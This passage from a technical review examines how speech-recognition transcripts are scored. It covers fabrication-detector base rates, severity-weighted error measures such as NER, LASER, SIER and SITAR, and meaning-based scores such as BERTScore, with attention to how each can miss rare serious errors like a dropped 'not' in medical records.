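| Base rate | GPT-4o mini | Decoder state | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15% (HALAS test clips) | 30% | 58% | 71% |
| 5% | 11% | 29% | 42% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

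Base rates this low are realistic. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) compares eight systems on standard benchmarks and reports fabrications in 0.007% to 0.014% of English samples. For speech that switches between languages, the range is 0.261% to 1.778%.

Waldendorf and colleagues found higher fabrication rates for two speech models, from 1.1% to 6.3% on European Parliament speeches in four languages and from 15.8% to 20.6% on telephone calls. Their automatic labeling was nearly always right when it marked a fabrication, but it found only 44% of the fabrications that human labelers had marked. If it found the same share in the test recordings, the true rates are about twice as high.

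The table assumes that a detector's false-alarm rate stays the same on other recordings, which is unlikely. GPT-4o mini flagged only 0.3% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of LibriSpeech, a set of clear audiobook recordings, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 0.3%. Most of those transcripts were nearly perfect, so there was little to mistake for a fabrication. The 2% figure is therefore a reason for caution with difficult audio and shouldn't be expected for all speech.

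A detector's false-alarm rate can also rise when it is used on a different kind of speech. Waldendorf and colleagues trained one detector on parliamentary speeches. Among transcripts without fabrications, it wrongly flagged about 2% of those from parliamentary speeches and about 70% of those from telephone calls.

A low false-alarm rate also does not guarantee useful flags. Sayed and colleagues tried a word-overlap rule on two recognisers, with false-alarm rates of only about 1.8% and 1.1% on some 10,000 utterances. Nearly all of its flags were still wrong, because there were very few fluent fabrications to find. For the second recogniser, the researchers estimate that the rule caught only 22% of these fabrications, with a plausible range of 7% to 51%. They had based the rule on HER, but after this check they renamed the result "divergence rate".

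False alarms matter less when the aim is to compare two systems. *AlignDPO* (2026), a study of models that read text aloud, used a detector that caught about 95% of errors, but only about 49% of its flags were correct. It compared models with McNemar's test, which considers only the examples where the detector flagged one model's output and not the other's, so false alarms that affect both models cancel out. Human labels supported the resulting order for three versions of one model, which had errors in 24, 10 and 5 of 53 clips. Different recognisers may trigger different false alarms, which wouldn't cancel out.

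A hospital looking for fabrications in its own records can't rely on this cancellation. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts contained fabrications, staff using the decoder-state detector would have to check about 915 recordings to find 67 of them, and would miss the other 33. That is far less work than checking all 10,000, but staff can do it only if the hospital keeps the audio, which Nabla's tool erased.

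## Scores that weight errors by severity

A fabrication rate treats a stray "okay" and an invented diagnosis as equals, and it can miss grave errors that involve no invention, such as a lost "not". Severity-weighted scores keep every error in the calculation but charge more for the worse ones. Let n₁ be the number of errors of one kind and v₁ the weight of each, n₂ and v₂ the same for a second kind, and so on, with N words in the reference:

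weighted error rate = (v₁n₁ + v₂n₂ + …) / N

Word error rate (WER) gives every wrong word a weight of 1. With any other weights, someone has to decide how much worse one error is than another.

### Weights from a search engine

Spoken search was an early use for weighted scores, because a query can survive many wrong words as long as the keywords are right. Nanjo and Kawahara (2004) proposed an error rate for weighted keywords and found that it tracked how well a program could pick out the important sentences in lectures. Nanjo, Misu and Kawahara (2005), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding considering Word Significance for Information Retrieval System*, extended the idea to all words and called the result weighted word error rate (WWER):

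WWER = (V_I + V_D + V_S) / V_N

V_N is the total weight of the words in the reference, V_I that of the inserted words and V_D that of the deleted words. For each substituted passage, the program separately totals the weights of the words the user said and of the words the recogniser wrote, then adds the larger total to V_S.

A program set these weights automatically, using the Microsoft software support articles that the system searched. It picked five words from each article that were common in it but rare elsewhere. A word's weight was the number of articles for which it was picked, with a minimum of 1. A second set of weights favoured phrases that resembled the language of the articles, and the final score combined the two.

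Suppose "printer" has a weight of 40, "print" 20, and "will" and "not" 1 each. A user says "printer will not print", which has a total weight of 62. If the recogniser writes "pointer", a word with a weight of 5, for "printer", the WWER is 40/62, or 65%. If it drops "not", the WWER is 1/62, or 1.6%. WER is 25% in both cases. These weights make sense for a search engine, which would probably find the same articles with or without the "not". In a medical record, they would hide the loss of a "not", which is one of the most dangerous errors.

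Nanjo and colleagues tested WWER against search success rather than human opinion. They used 499 spoken queries and counted a search as successful if the right article was among the top ten results. The ordinary recogniser had a WER of 19.27% and a success rate of 60.52%. When they set it to choose the transcript with the lowest expected WWER, WER rose to 20.31%, but the success rate rose to 61.72%. When they set it to minimise WER instead, WER fell to 18.68% and the success rate fell to 60.12%. These results fit the argument for weighting, but the success rates represent 302, 308 and 300 successful searches, so chance could explain the differences.

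### Captions graded by hand

Live television captions use a weighted score in which a person judges every error. Romero-Fresco and Martínez published it in 2015 as the NER model, named after the terms in its formula:

accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total penalty for editing errors, such as a captioner leaving out something important to keep up, and R is the total penalty for recognition errors. According to Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality*, the penalties are:

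- 1 for a serious error, which gives viewers false information that they could believe
- 0.5 for a standard error, which confuses viewers or loses information
- 0.25 for a minor error, which doesn't affect comprehension

An edit that loses no information does not lower the score. Captions need an accuracy of at least 98% to pass, a threshold based on tests with viewers.

The definition of a serious error fits fabrications well. A believable invented sentence gets the highest penalty, while obvious nonsense gets half as much because viewers can tell something has gone wrong.

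Regulators, broadcasters and captioning companies in eight countries, including Australia, Spain and the UK, use the model, according to GALMA, the research group that develops it. Canada's broadcasting regulator has required 98% accuracy for live captions since 2019. At 180 words a minute, a ten-minute clip contains 1,800 words, so it can lose 36 points and still meet that requirement. If it had no other errors, it could contain 36 serious ones, about one every 17 seconds.

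Trivial errors can also outweigh worse ones in practice. Romero-Fresco and Fresno, in *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, describe a 2018 comparison of speech recognisers from Microsoft and Google on eight clips from the British broadcaster Sky:

| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 96% | 95.5% |
| Errors per minute | about 21 | about 28 |
| Minor | 65% | 80% |
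| Standard | 33% | 19% |
| Serious | 2% | 1% |
| Standard and serious errors per minute | about 7.4 | about 5.6 |

Microsoft's captions scored higher even though Google's contained fewer errors likely to cause comprehension problems. Google's captions had no punctuation in three clips, which added many minor errors. Based on these rounded figures, Google would have scored higher only if each minor error had lowered the score by less than about 0.11 points instead of 0.25.

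The official ranking may be right. Romero-Fresco and Fresno found that a single missing full stop did little harm, but several in the same passage made the captions hard to follow. A score that ignored small errors would miss the problems they can cause for viewers when they add up.

Another of their comparisons shows how little can be learned about serious errors from accuracy scores. Two stenographers and two automatic systems each captioned the same three ten-minute clips for the American company Vitac. The stenographers averaged 99.1% accuracy and the automatic systems 96.3%. But the stenographers made about 12 serious errors (4% of 307) and the systems about 13 (1% of 1,295). Because the percentages are rounded, the systems' count could be anywhere from 7 to 19. Nearly all of the gap in accuracy came from minor and standard errors.

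Before Canada adopted the model, Romero-Fresco trained 11 hearing evaluators and 10 who were deaf or hard of hearing. The trial concluded that trained evaluators gave consistent results, in line with what users wanted from captions. In the largest NER evaluation so far, evaluators' accuracy figures differed by about 0.1 percentage points. However, in an 1,800-word clip, 0.1 points equals a penalty of 1.8, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the clip contained a serious error and still report almost the same accuracy.

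### Language models as graders

Grading captions by hand is slow, so Romero-Fresco and colleagues built NER Buddy, a tool that uses a language model to grade them. In an early test, the model gave 75 of 105 errors the same grade as a human evaluator. It couldn't reliably separate standard errors from serious ones until the researchers renamed the categories "nonsensical information" and "misleading information".

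NER Buddy still had trouble with context. In one clip, a teacher at a whiteboard says "I'm not a good drawer", and the captions have "draw". NER Buddy marked this as a serious error, but a viewer who could see the whiteboard would hardly notice it. After the researchers trained the model on human-graded examples, its overall accuracy scores were within 0.25 points of the human ones. As with the human evaluators, similar overall scores don't show that the graders agreed on the rare serious errors.

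Parulekar and Jyothi (2025), in *LASER*, wrote a new scale for Indian languages, in which WER punishes many harmless differences. Hindi speakers can write some compounds as one word or two, and English loan words such as "ice cream" have several accepted spellings. LASER deducts nothing for these, 0.5 for a small grammatical or spelling error, and 1 for a wrong, missing or added word that matters:

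LASER score = 1 − total penalty / number of reference words

A language model compares the two texts, lists the errors under each heading and adds up the penalties. In one example, a speaker named New York, Spain, Russia, London and Dubai. The recogniser spelled some of the names differently and used another word for Russia, which resulted in a WER of 66.7%. LASER gave the transcript a perfect score of 1, and human graders gave it 0.92.

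LASER's heaviest penalty is the same as WER's penalty for a single wrong word. LASER therefore gives grave errors more weight only relative to harmless ones, by reducing the penalty for the harmless ones. It penalizes an added adjective and an added diagnosis equally if both change the meaning.

On 172 Hindi sentences, scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.94 with human scores. But the human raters received the same instructions and examples as the model, and the researchers calculated both sets of scores with the same penalties. The correlation therefore shows that the model can apply the scale as people do, but not that people consider a major error twice as bad as a minor one.

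SMART, the method behind the TED talk example of a lost "not", uses only two grades, "consequential" and "inconsequential". A program divides the differences between the texts into short segments. A language model then answers a fixed list of questions about each segment, including how the meaning changed and whether a reader could recover the intended meaning from context. It can also use the reference transcripts of the ten utterances before and the ten after. Fixed rules convert its answers into a grade.

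Gu and colleagues use these labels to calculate a Semantic Impact Error Rate (SIER), which ignores inconsequential errors. It has three versions:

- SIER by utterance = utterances with a consequential error / all utterances
- SIER by word = word edits inside consequential segments / words in the reference
- SIER by chunk = chunks of the system's output inside consequential segments / chunks in the reference

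A chunk is a word in either language, whereas the version by word counts single characters in Chinese. The researchers tested seven recognisers on 3.4 hours of Mandarin lessons and 7.2 hours of English TED talks. Two commercial systems, from Alibaba's Qwen family and ByteDance's Doubao, changed places depending on the score:

| | Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans | Doubao Filetrans | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
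| Ordinary error rate | 9.64% | 11.13% | Qwen |
| SIER by word | 3.60% | 3.42% | Doubao |
| SIER by chunk | 3.82% | 4.03% | Qwen |
| SIER by utterance | 56.75% | 62.10% | Qwen |

The paper presents the reversal between the first two rows as evidence that lexical accuracy and semantic impact can rank systems differently. They do here, but the reversal is small and appears in only one of the three versions of SIER. Doubao made fewer consequential word errors than Qwen, but they affected more utterances, so someone who wants as many trustworthy utterances as possible would still choose Qwen.

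The choice of unit matters even more for Whisper large-v3. Of the five open models, it had the highest ordinary error rate (24.41%) and the highest SIER by word (16.05%), but the lowest SIER by utterance (75.59%). Very long errors in a limited number of utterances would produce this pattern. Loops and fabrications could cause such errors, though Gu and colleagues don't analyse them.

To test the labels, five people independently judged 300 segments from each data set, and their majority verdict was used as the reference. SMART's labels had an F1 of 0.843 against these judgements, compared with 0.745 when the same language model gave a verdict directly. With three other language models, SMART's F1 ranged from 0.774 to 0.795. This is better evidence about severity than LASER's correlation, because the people judged whether each error mattered instead of totalling fixed penalties. But the labels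 show only whether an error is consequential, so a changed meeting room and a tenfold overdose would get the same label.

### Letting the worst error set the score

All these scores add penalties together, so enough small errors can equal a large one. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, use a formula that prevents this within an utterance. They sort errors into three tiers:

- Tier 0: the wording changes but the situation it describes doesn't.
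- Tier 1: the listener would misunderstand something, but the intended outcome stays the same.
- Tier 2: the outcome changes, such as a decision or an action.

In one test text, a speaker hasn't yet approved a draft. An added "uh" is a tier 0 error. Changing "The figures look right" to "Most of the figures look right" is tier 1, because the draft still needs approval. Changing "Do not send it to the client until I approve it" to permission to send it before approval is tier 2.

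The worst error in the utterance fixes a base score b, normally 0, 1 or 2. The other errors can then add up to a third of a point:

score = b + Q/3

Q starts at 0 and approaches 1 as errors accumulate, without reaching it. If all n errors are in the same tier:

Q = 1 − 0.681ⁿ⁻¹

For mixed errors, the calculation starts with the lowest tier. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the number of errors in each tier, leaving out the one that set the base score:

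Q₀ = 1 − 0.681^x₀

Q₁ = 1 − 0.681^(x₁ + Q₀)

Q₂ = 1 − 0.681^(x₂ + Q₁)

The Q for the worst error's tier goes into the score. Since Q₀ is always below 1, all the tier 0 errors together add less to the exponent than a single extra tier 1 error does. The same holds one tier up. Some results are:

| Errors in one utterance | Score |
|---|---|
| One in tier 0 | 0 |
| Seven in tier 0 | 0.300 |
| Any number in tier 0 | less than 0.334 |
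| One in tier 1 | 1 |
| One in tier 1 and six in tier 0 | 1.097 |
| Two in tier 1 | 1.106 |
| One in tier 2 | 2 |

No number of trivial errors can therefore outweigh one grave error in the same utterance. The formula is still fairly coarse for the most severe errors. Lu and colleagues began with more severity levels but found too few examples of the highest ones to train on, so they merged those levels into tier 2.

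Language models assigned the tiers for the training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded each error three times, and four agents using GPT-5.6 reviewed the grades. If the majority grade and the reviewed grade were one tier apart, the base score moved by a third of a point towards the majority grade. The researchers discarded cases where the two grades were further apart. They trained a much smaller model on the resulting scores, so that anyone could score a transcript without paying for a large language model. Dividing the scores by 7/3, the formula's upper limit, puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

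The formula's guarantee doesn't extend to this trained scorer, which only estimates what the formula would give. The researchers tested it on 30 English texts, each with 11 combinations of planned errors. For transcripts with a single error, the results were:

| Planned error | Formula, rescaled | Scorer's average | Middle half of its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.058 to 0.099 |
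| Tier 1 | 0.429 | 0.518 | 0.391 to 0.641 |
| Tier 2 | 0.857 | 0.661 | 0.571 to 0.760 |

The scorer separates trivial errors from the rest well, but its scores for tiers 1 and 2 overlap. A score of 0.6 could easily mean either a misunderstanding or a wrong action. The overlap is probably larger on ordinary material, because the researchers picked these 30 texts from 35 to maximise the separation between the two tiers.

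Four further examples each omit one "not" from a different 19-word text, so each has a WER of 5.3%. In the two texts about a meeting, reversing whether a woman called Maya will attend scored 0.83, and reversing whether she is free for lunch scored 0.80. In the two about booking a flight, reversing which flight the speaker wants scored 0.71, and reversing the reason for the choice scored 0.68. The scorer rated the more important reversal as more severe in each pair, but it also rated the error about lunch as more severe than the error about which flight the speaker wants.

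Two PhD students also graded the 120 individual errors in the test and agreed on 90% of them. Seven of their 12 disagreements were over whether an error belonged in tier 1 or tier 2, a distinction the scorer also has trouble with. Lu and colleagues used the final grades, and their own rule that higher tiers take priority, to work out which of two transcripts of the same text should score worse. The scorer's ranking matched theirs in 84% of comparisons, and in 91% of those where one transcript had more tier 2 errors than the other. Because the students didn't rank whole transcripts, the test can't show whether readers would accept the priority rule.

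### How heavy the weight has to be

The two systems in the earlier example, both with a WER of 5.0%, can be used to test these scales. System A made 600 minor errors, and system B made 500 plus ten invented sentences. If each invented sentence counts as one error, it must weigh more than ten times as much as a minor error for system B to score worse.

In general, the break-even weight is the number of minor errors a system avoids divided by the number of grave errors it adds. If system B had invented only one sentence, the weight would have to exceed 100. Rarer failures must therefore be weighted more heavily to change the ranking.

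The NER model's penalties of 1 and 0.25 make a serious error only four times as costly as a minor one. On that scale, system B could invent up to 24 sentences and still score better than system A. The next table applies each scale to the original example, assuming that graders put the small slips in the lowest grade that fits and the inventions in the highest:

| Scale | System A | System B | Worse system |
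|---|---|---|---|
| WER, total wrong words | 600 | 600 | Equal |
| NER, total penalty | 150 | 135 | A |
| LASER, total penalty | 300 | 350 | B |
| SIER by utterance | 0% | 1% | B |

LASER's heaviest penalty is only twice its lightest, but it still ranks system B as worse because it penalizes each added word, so a ten-word invention adds 10 penalty points. With per-word penalties, giving invented words any weight above that of a minor error is enough to separate these two systems. But this works only because the inventions are long. If system B had instead made ten one-word errors as serious as a lost "not", it would receive 260 penalty points and rank as better than system A.

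SIER avoids the problem by giving minor errors no weight, provided the labels are right. SMART's published precision and recall imply that it wrongly labels about 5% of harmless segments as consequential. At that rate, it would report about 30 consequential errors for system A, all of them false alarms. For system B, it would report about 33, made up of about 25 false alarms and eight of the ten inventions, so the two systems would look nearly the same. There could be fewer false alarms if an error like "a" for "the" is easier to recognize as harmless than the segments in SMART's test.

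Even with perfect labels, a two-grade scale can count the worst errors together with less serious ones. On a test set of 1,000 utterances, a system that changes the meeting room in 20 utterances has a SIER of 2%, while one that invents a diagnosis in ten has a SIER of 1%.

SITAR has the same problem when its users compare whole systems. Lu and colleagues score each utterance separately and then take the ordinary mean. Within an utterance, one tier 2 error outweighs any number of tier 1 errors, but in the mean it counts only as much as two tier 1 errors in separate utterances. Over 1,000 utterances, a system with 30 tier 1 errors, each in a separate utterance, would average 0.030 before rescaling. A system with ten tier 2 errors would average 0.020 and look better.

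The trained scorer makes this worse, because its average score for a tier 2 error is only about eight times its average for a trivial one. That is below the break-even weight of 10. If each minor error falls in a different utterance and correct transcripts score 0, the calculation is:

system A = 600 × 0.081 / 1,000 = 0.049

system B = (500 × 0.081 + 10 × 0.661) / 1,000 = 0.047

System B again looks slightly better. If the minor errors fall at random, so that some utterances contain several, the two systems score about the same. A weighted average can therefore hide rare, severe errors just as WER does, even when the score for each utterance reflects them correctly.

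Much heavier weights would fix the ranking, but the score would then vary a lot from one test set to the next. If an invented sentence had a weight of 1,000, a single one would add more to the total than all of system A's minor errors combined, so the score would be little more than a count of invented sentences.

### Who should set the weights

The right weight for an error depends on how the transcript will be used. For a search engine, Nanjo and colleagues could derive weights from the articles it searched. No similar source exists for the harm an error does to a reader, so the other scales depend on judgement. Researchers chose the penalties for NER and LASER and the spacing of SITAR's tiers, and language models sorted the errors in SITAR's training data into those tiers.

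Even people who share a scale can apply it differently. Romero-Fresco and colleagues report that trained NER evaluators disagreed about a missing comma after "however". Evaluators who see live captions as a transcript of speech don't count it as an error. Others count it as a minor one because some viewers depend on correct written language, including deaf people whose first language is a sign language and people reading in a second language. In 2024, the captioning company AI-Media asked the NER Buddy team for common criteria, and they settled on a compromise. In medicine, researchers have asked clinicians to judge the errors.

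Readers also may not add up errors at all. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026), in *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, used 900 French sentences, each with two faulty transcripts. At least five people had chosen the better transcript of each pair. When everyone agreed, their choice had the lower WER only 62.5% of the time, partly because the two transcripts often had the same WER.

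The researchers then tried counting only the corrections needed to make a transcript acceptable, as defined by a cut-off on a score that compares the meaning of two sentences. At the best cut-off, the count matched the unanimous choices 67.9% of the time, much less often than the meaning score did on its own. They suggest that readers respond to how severe the errors are rather than how many serious ones there are. This would support SITAR's emphasis on the worst error, but the drop could also come from the many ties that whole-number counts produce. They also warn that readers differ on what is acceptable.

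Publishing the number of errors at each severity grade makes the choice of weights less important. The Sky comparison did this, so a reader who cares little about punctuation can see that Google's captions had fewer standard and serious errors, regardless of the official accuracy figures. A hospital could likewise count only the serious errors, or set its own weight for invented symptoms, but it would still depend on the graders to recognise them.

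## Scores that compare meaning

Severity scales need a person or a model to grade each error. Meaning-based scores instead measure how similar the reference and the transcript are in meaning, so writing "I am" for "I'm" should barely change the score, while writing "cap" for "cat" should change it more.

### From sentences to vectors

Most of these scores start with a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which learned from billions of words by predicting missing ones. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in one common version). Tokens that tend to appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vector also depends on the rest of the sentence, so the two uses of "can" in "I can open the can" get different vectors.

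The usual way to compare two vectors, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

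Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, averaged the token vectors of each text into a single vector, then defined:

Semantic Distance = 1 − cosine similarity

In one example, the speaker says "This is a cat". The transcripts "This is the cat" and "This is a cap" both have a WER of 25%, but their Semantic Distances are 0.0077 and 0.0157, respectively. The score correctly ranks "cap" as the worse error, but the gap is modest. In an average over a test set, ten errors like "cap" would add only about as much as twenty like "the".

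Kim and colleagues first tested Semantic Distance without human judges, by checking whether voice assistant software could still work out what the user wanted. They took a recogniser's transcripts, which had a WER of 6.16%, and made two artificial sets with the same WER. In one set the errors were random words, and in the other they were mostly harmless, such as an extra "a" or two words in the wrong order. The software identified the user's intention in 94.28% of commands with random errors and 96.22% with harmless ones. Semantic Distance also rated the harmless set as better, while WER rated the two equally. But the researchers had designed the sets to differ in how much the errors changed the meaning, so the test was fairly easy to pass.

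In a follow-up study, *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to listen to recordings and rate each transcript as an exact match, useful, wrong or nonsense. Across about 71,000 ratings, the best version of Semantic Distance correlated at 0.59 with their judgments, compared with 0.36 for WER.

Some of that advantage has little to do with meaning. The paper lists the five transcripts that ranked much worse by WER than by Semantic Distance. All five differ from the reference only in spelling, spacing or contractions, such as "hotdogs" for "hot dogs". Better normalisation would have removed some of these differences without a neural network.

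### Matching token by token

*BERTScore* (2019) introduced a score for machine-written text in general, and its first tests were on translations and image captions. It keeps the token vectors separate instead of averaging them into one. Each token in one text pairs with the most similar token in the other:

recall = average similarity of each reference token to its closest match in the transcript

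precision = average similarity of each transcript token to its closest match in the reference

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A synonym or a different spelling therefore lowers the score less than an unrelated word does. Missing words lower recall and invented words lower precision, but both are averages, so a short bad passage can have little effect when the rest of the transcript is long and accurate. Suppose a recogniser transcribes 12 words correctly and then invents a ten-word sentence. If each invented word has a similarity of 0.85 to its closest match, precision is (12 + 8.5) / 22, and the BERTScore is about 0.96. After 100 correct words, the same invented sentence gives a score of 0.99.

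Raw BERTScores bunch near the top of the scale, so even unrelated words can score 0.85. *SeMaScore* (Sasindran, Yelchuri and Prabhakar, 2024) reports a score of 0.98 for "Something" in place of "Smoking". Rescaling, which BERTScore's developers proposed for this problem, lowered it only to 0.86. BERTScore also penalises loops lightly, because every repeated word can match the same word in the correct transcript. When a recogniser wrote "Thank you thank thank thank lord" for "Thank you lord", the BERTScore was 0.89 and the WER was 100%.

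SeMaScore, the alternative that Sasindran and colleagues propose, brings some of the error counting back. A program lines up the two texts by their letters and divides them into matching segments, so that "sand wich" pairs with "sandwich". Each segment then gets a score:

segment score = cosine similarity × (1 − share of mismatched characters)

The final score is a weighted average that gives more weight to segments closer in meaning to the whole reference. Replacing "Smoking" with "Something" scores 0.3, and the loop scores 0.62.

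For validation, two language specialists compared 600 transcripts with the references. The speakers had dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. The specialists sorted the transcripts by whether the meaning was fully preserved, mostly preserved or entirely different. Where it was entirely different, BERTScore still averaged 0.90, while SeMaScore averaged 0.68. SeMaScore's lower average is an improvement, but its standard deviation was 0.16, so some transcripts that had lost the speaker's meaning probably still scored above 0.8.

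### A version for medicine

Neither score gives extra weight to a drug name. Shor, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical BERTScore*, calculated BERTScore twice, once on all the words and once on the medical ones alone:

Clinical BERTScore = k × BERTScore on medical words + (1 − k) × BERTScore on all words

The medical list has about 20,000 words for diseases, drugs, treatments and findings, plus numbers. The researchers tried 11 values of k and chose 0.4.

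They also showed eighteen people with clinical backgrounds sentences from videos about colonoscopies, each with two faulty transcripts, and asked them to pick the less useful transcript or say that the two were about the same. In one sentence, a patient "elects to go under Propofol sedation". One transcript had Prilosec, a heartburn drug, in place of the sedative, and the other had "selects" in place of "elects".

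Clinical BERTScore matched the clinicians' majority verdict 75.9% of the time, and ordinary BERTScore matched it 67.2% of the time. When more than four in five clinicians agreed, the scores matched 87.5% and 84.4% of the time. The survey had 149 sentences, and the researchers used half of them to tune the scores. The percentages fit 44 and 39 correct answers out of 58, and 28 and 27 out of 32, so the medical weighting made a difference on very few sentences.

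The survey also left out the errors that matter most here. The researchers inserted an error into one transcript in each pair, always in a rare word of at least five letters, so the inserted error could never be a lost "no" or "not". The other transcript came from a real recogniser, but they discarded any more than three edits from the original, which rules out long fabrications. The word list also has gaps. Clinical BERTScore went wrong when "feeding vessels" became "seeding vessels", because "feeding" isn't a medical term on its own.

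### Asking questions about the transcript

Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, do without vectors. They use three language models in turn:

1. The first reads the reference and writes as many questions about it as it can.
2. The second answers the questions twice, once from the reference and once from the transcript.
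3. The third decides whether each pair of answers means the same.

Answer Error Rate (AER) = questions with different answers / all questions

An error raises the AER more when it changes more answers, so a misspelling that changes none has no effect on the score. On European Parliament speeches, a small version of Whisper had a WER of 36.9% and a large one 19.0%, but their AERs were 45.1% and 43.5%. Pulikodan and colleagues conclude that a lower WER may bring little benefit to software that relies on a language model.

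Many of the differences may also have nothing to do with the recogniser. On audiobook recordings, the best system got fewer than 3% of the words wrong, yet 26.4% of the answers differed. The paper reports no control in which the second model answers twice from the same reference, so we can't tell how often its answers vary on their own. The researchers also didn't ask people whether AER matched their own judgement.

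AER is especially weak at detecting fabrications because every question comes from the reference. In the earlier example of a patient with an aching ankle, the transcript added that the patient took Metformin. Questions about the ankle would get the same answers from both texts, and nothing in the reference would lead the first model to generate a question about diabetes. A second set of questions, based on the transcript, could test for such additions.

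A language model can also judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *Interactive ASR* (2026) tested this on 120 pairs of texts, which 23 ordinary annotators and five experts also judged. The model's verdicts correlated at 0.83 with the average human verdict, about the same as the experts' 0.81. Half of the pairs differed in meaning by the model's first estimate, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would find a rare bad transcript among many good ones.

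### Which transcript readers prefer

The fairest comparisons of these scores ask readers to choose between two faulty transcripts, then check how often each score makes the same choice. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, did this with the French sentences from the study of readers' preferences in the previous section. Where the readers were unanimous, the agreement was:

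| Score | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| WER | 63% |
| Character error rate | 77% |
| Semantic Distance, best version | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 94% |

Semantic Distance agreed with readers between 59% and 90% of the time, depending on the language model and how the researchers combined its token vectors. With a poor choice of model and method, it agreed with readers less often than WER did.

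A similar study in English, *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. In it, 119 people compared transcripts of clear audiobook recordings and chose the one that preserved the meaning better and was easier to read. WER matched their unanimous choices 75.5% of the time, and character error rate matched them 86.3% of the time. The best version of Semantic Distance did slightly better than character error rate, but the difference could be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues recommend character error rate as the default and a meaning-based score as a second check. But in Kim and colleagues' follow-up on Semantic Distance, character error rate had a correlation of only 0.14 with annotators' ratings, well below WER's.

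These percentages are also averages. If one comparison in twenty depended on a dropped "not", a score could get all of those wrong and still agree with readers 95% of the time.

### Disordered speech

The strongest support for meaning-based scores comes from work with people whose speech is hard to recognise. Google researchers adapted a recogniser separately for each of 15 people with speech impairments. Average WERs fell from about 66% to between 14% and 22%. A developer might still refuse to release a system with error rates that high, but the speakers said it was useful for controlling devices at home, dictating emails and talking with friends.

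In *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (Tobin, Li and colleagues, 2022), speech-language pathologists rated 3,473 speech recognition errors on disordered speech. They read each transcript and guessed what the speaker meant before looking at the reference. They judged that all or most of the meaning had survived in 47% of cases. BERTScore predicted their ratings better than WER did, and the two together did better than either alone.

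Two of the transcripts had the same WER, 25%, but different BERTScores. The one that dropped the last word of "Come right back please" scored 0.86, and the pathologists rated the error harmless. The one that turned "I have a headache" into "I have a head" scored 0.69, and they rated the error major. BERTScore didn't always rank errors as the pathologists did. A transcript that wrote "First" for the name "Faust" scored 0.79, higher than the 0.75 for one that wrote "Okay 9:30 five" for "Okay, nine thirty five", though the pathologists considered the error in the name more serious.

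Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, combined three scores for dysarthric speech:

combined score = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × similarity in sound

Entailment here is the probability that each text implies the other, as estimated by a model trained to compare statements. Six people rated 100 transcripts from 1 to 5 for intelligibility and how well they kept the intended meaning. The combined score correlated at 0.89 with their ratings, higher than any of its parts. One transcript with many repeated sounds had a WER of 256%, but a reader could still follow it.

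*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) uses this combined score alongside WER for another reason. A long loop can push one utterance's WER into the thousands and distort the average, but the combined score has a limit. The limit makes the average more stable, but it also means that a runaway fabrication counts no more than any other failed transcript.

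*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial systems on 732 utterances from eight speakers, scoring the transcripts with WER, BERTScore and SeMaScore. The results suggest that the two meaning-based scores add little to WER overall. They were informative mainly for transcripts that had many wrong words but preserved part of what the speaker meant.

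Those transcripts are the opposite of the ones that cause rare, severe harm. For a person with dysarthria, WER can be high even when the message gets through, and a score that forgives harmless differences corrects this. In a medical record, the danger is a transcript with a low WER that has lost or reversed one crucial fact. A score's ability to forgive harmless differences is little evidence that it can detect such an error. BERTScore, for example, was only a rough guide to which transcripts in HALAS contained fabrications.

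### Opposites with similar vectors

*WER is Unaware*, the study in which clinicians rated transcription errors, uses the phrases "some mild pain" and "no mild pain" to illustrate the problem. They mean opposite things to a clinician, but they share most of their words and the same topic, so their vectors are likely to be close.

The study doesn't give a similarity score for that pair, but others have measured comparable pairs. Phukon and colleagues found a BERTScore of 0.87 between "The project deadline is flexible" and "The project deadline is not flexible". Scores can be even less sensitive to negation in longer sentences, because one small word has less influence on the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one saying that money "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their cosine similarity was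 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this to the vectors mostly representing a text's topic, which is the same whether a sentence affirms or denies a symptom. Training a model on medical text doesn't necessarily help. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every model gave negated sentences and sentences with opposite words a higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as nearly the same in meaning. The sample was too small for a statistical test.

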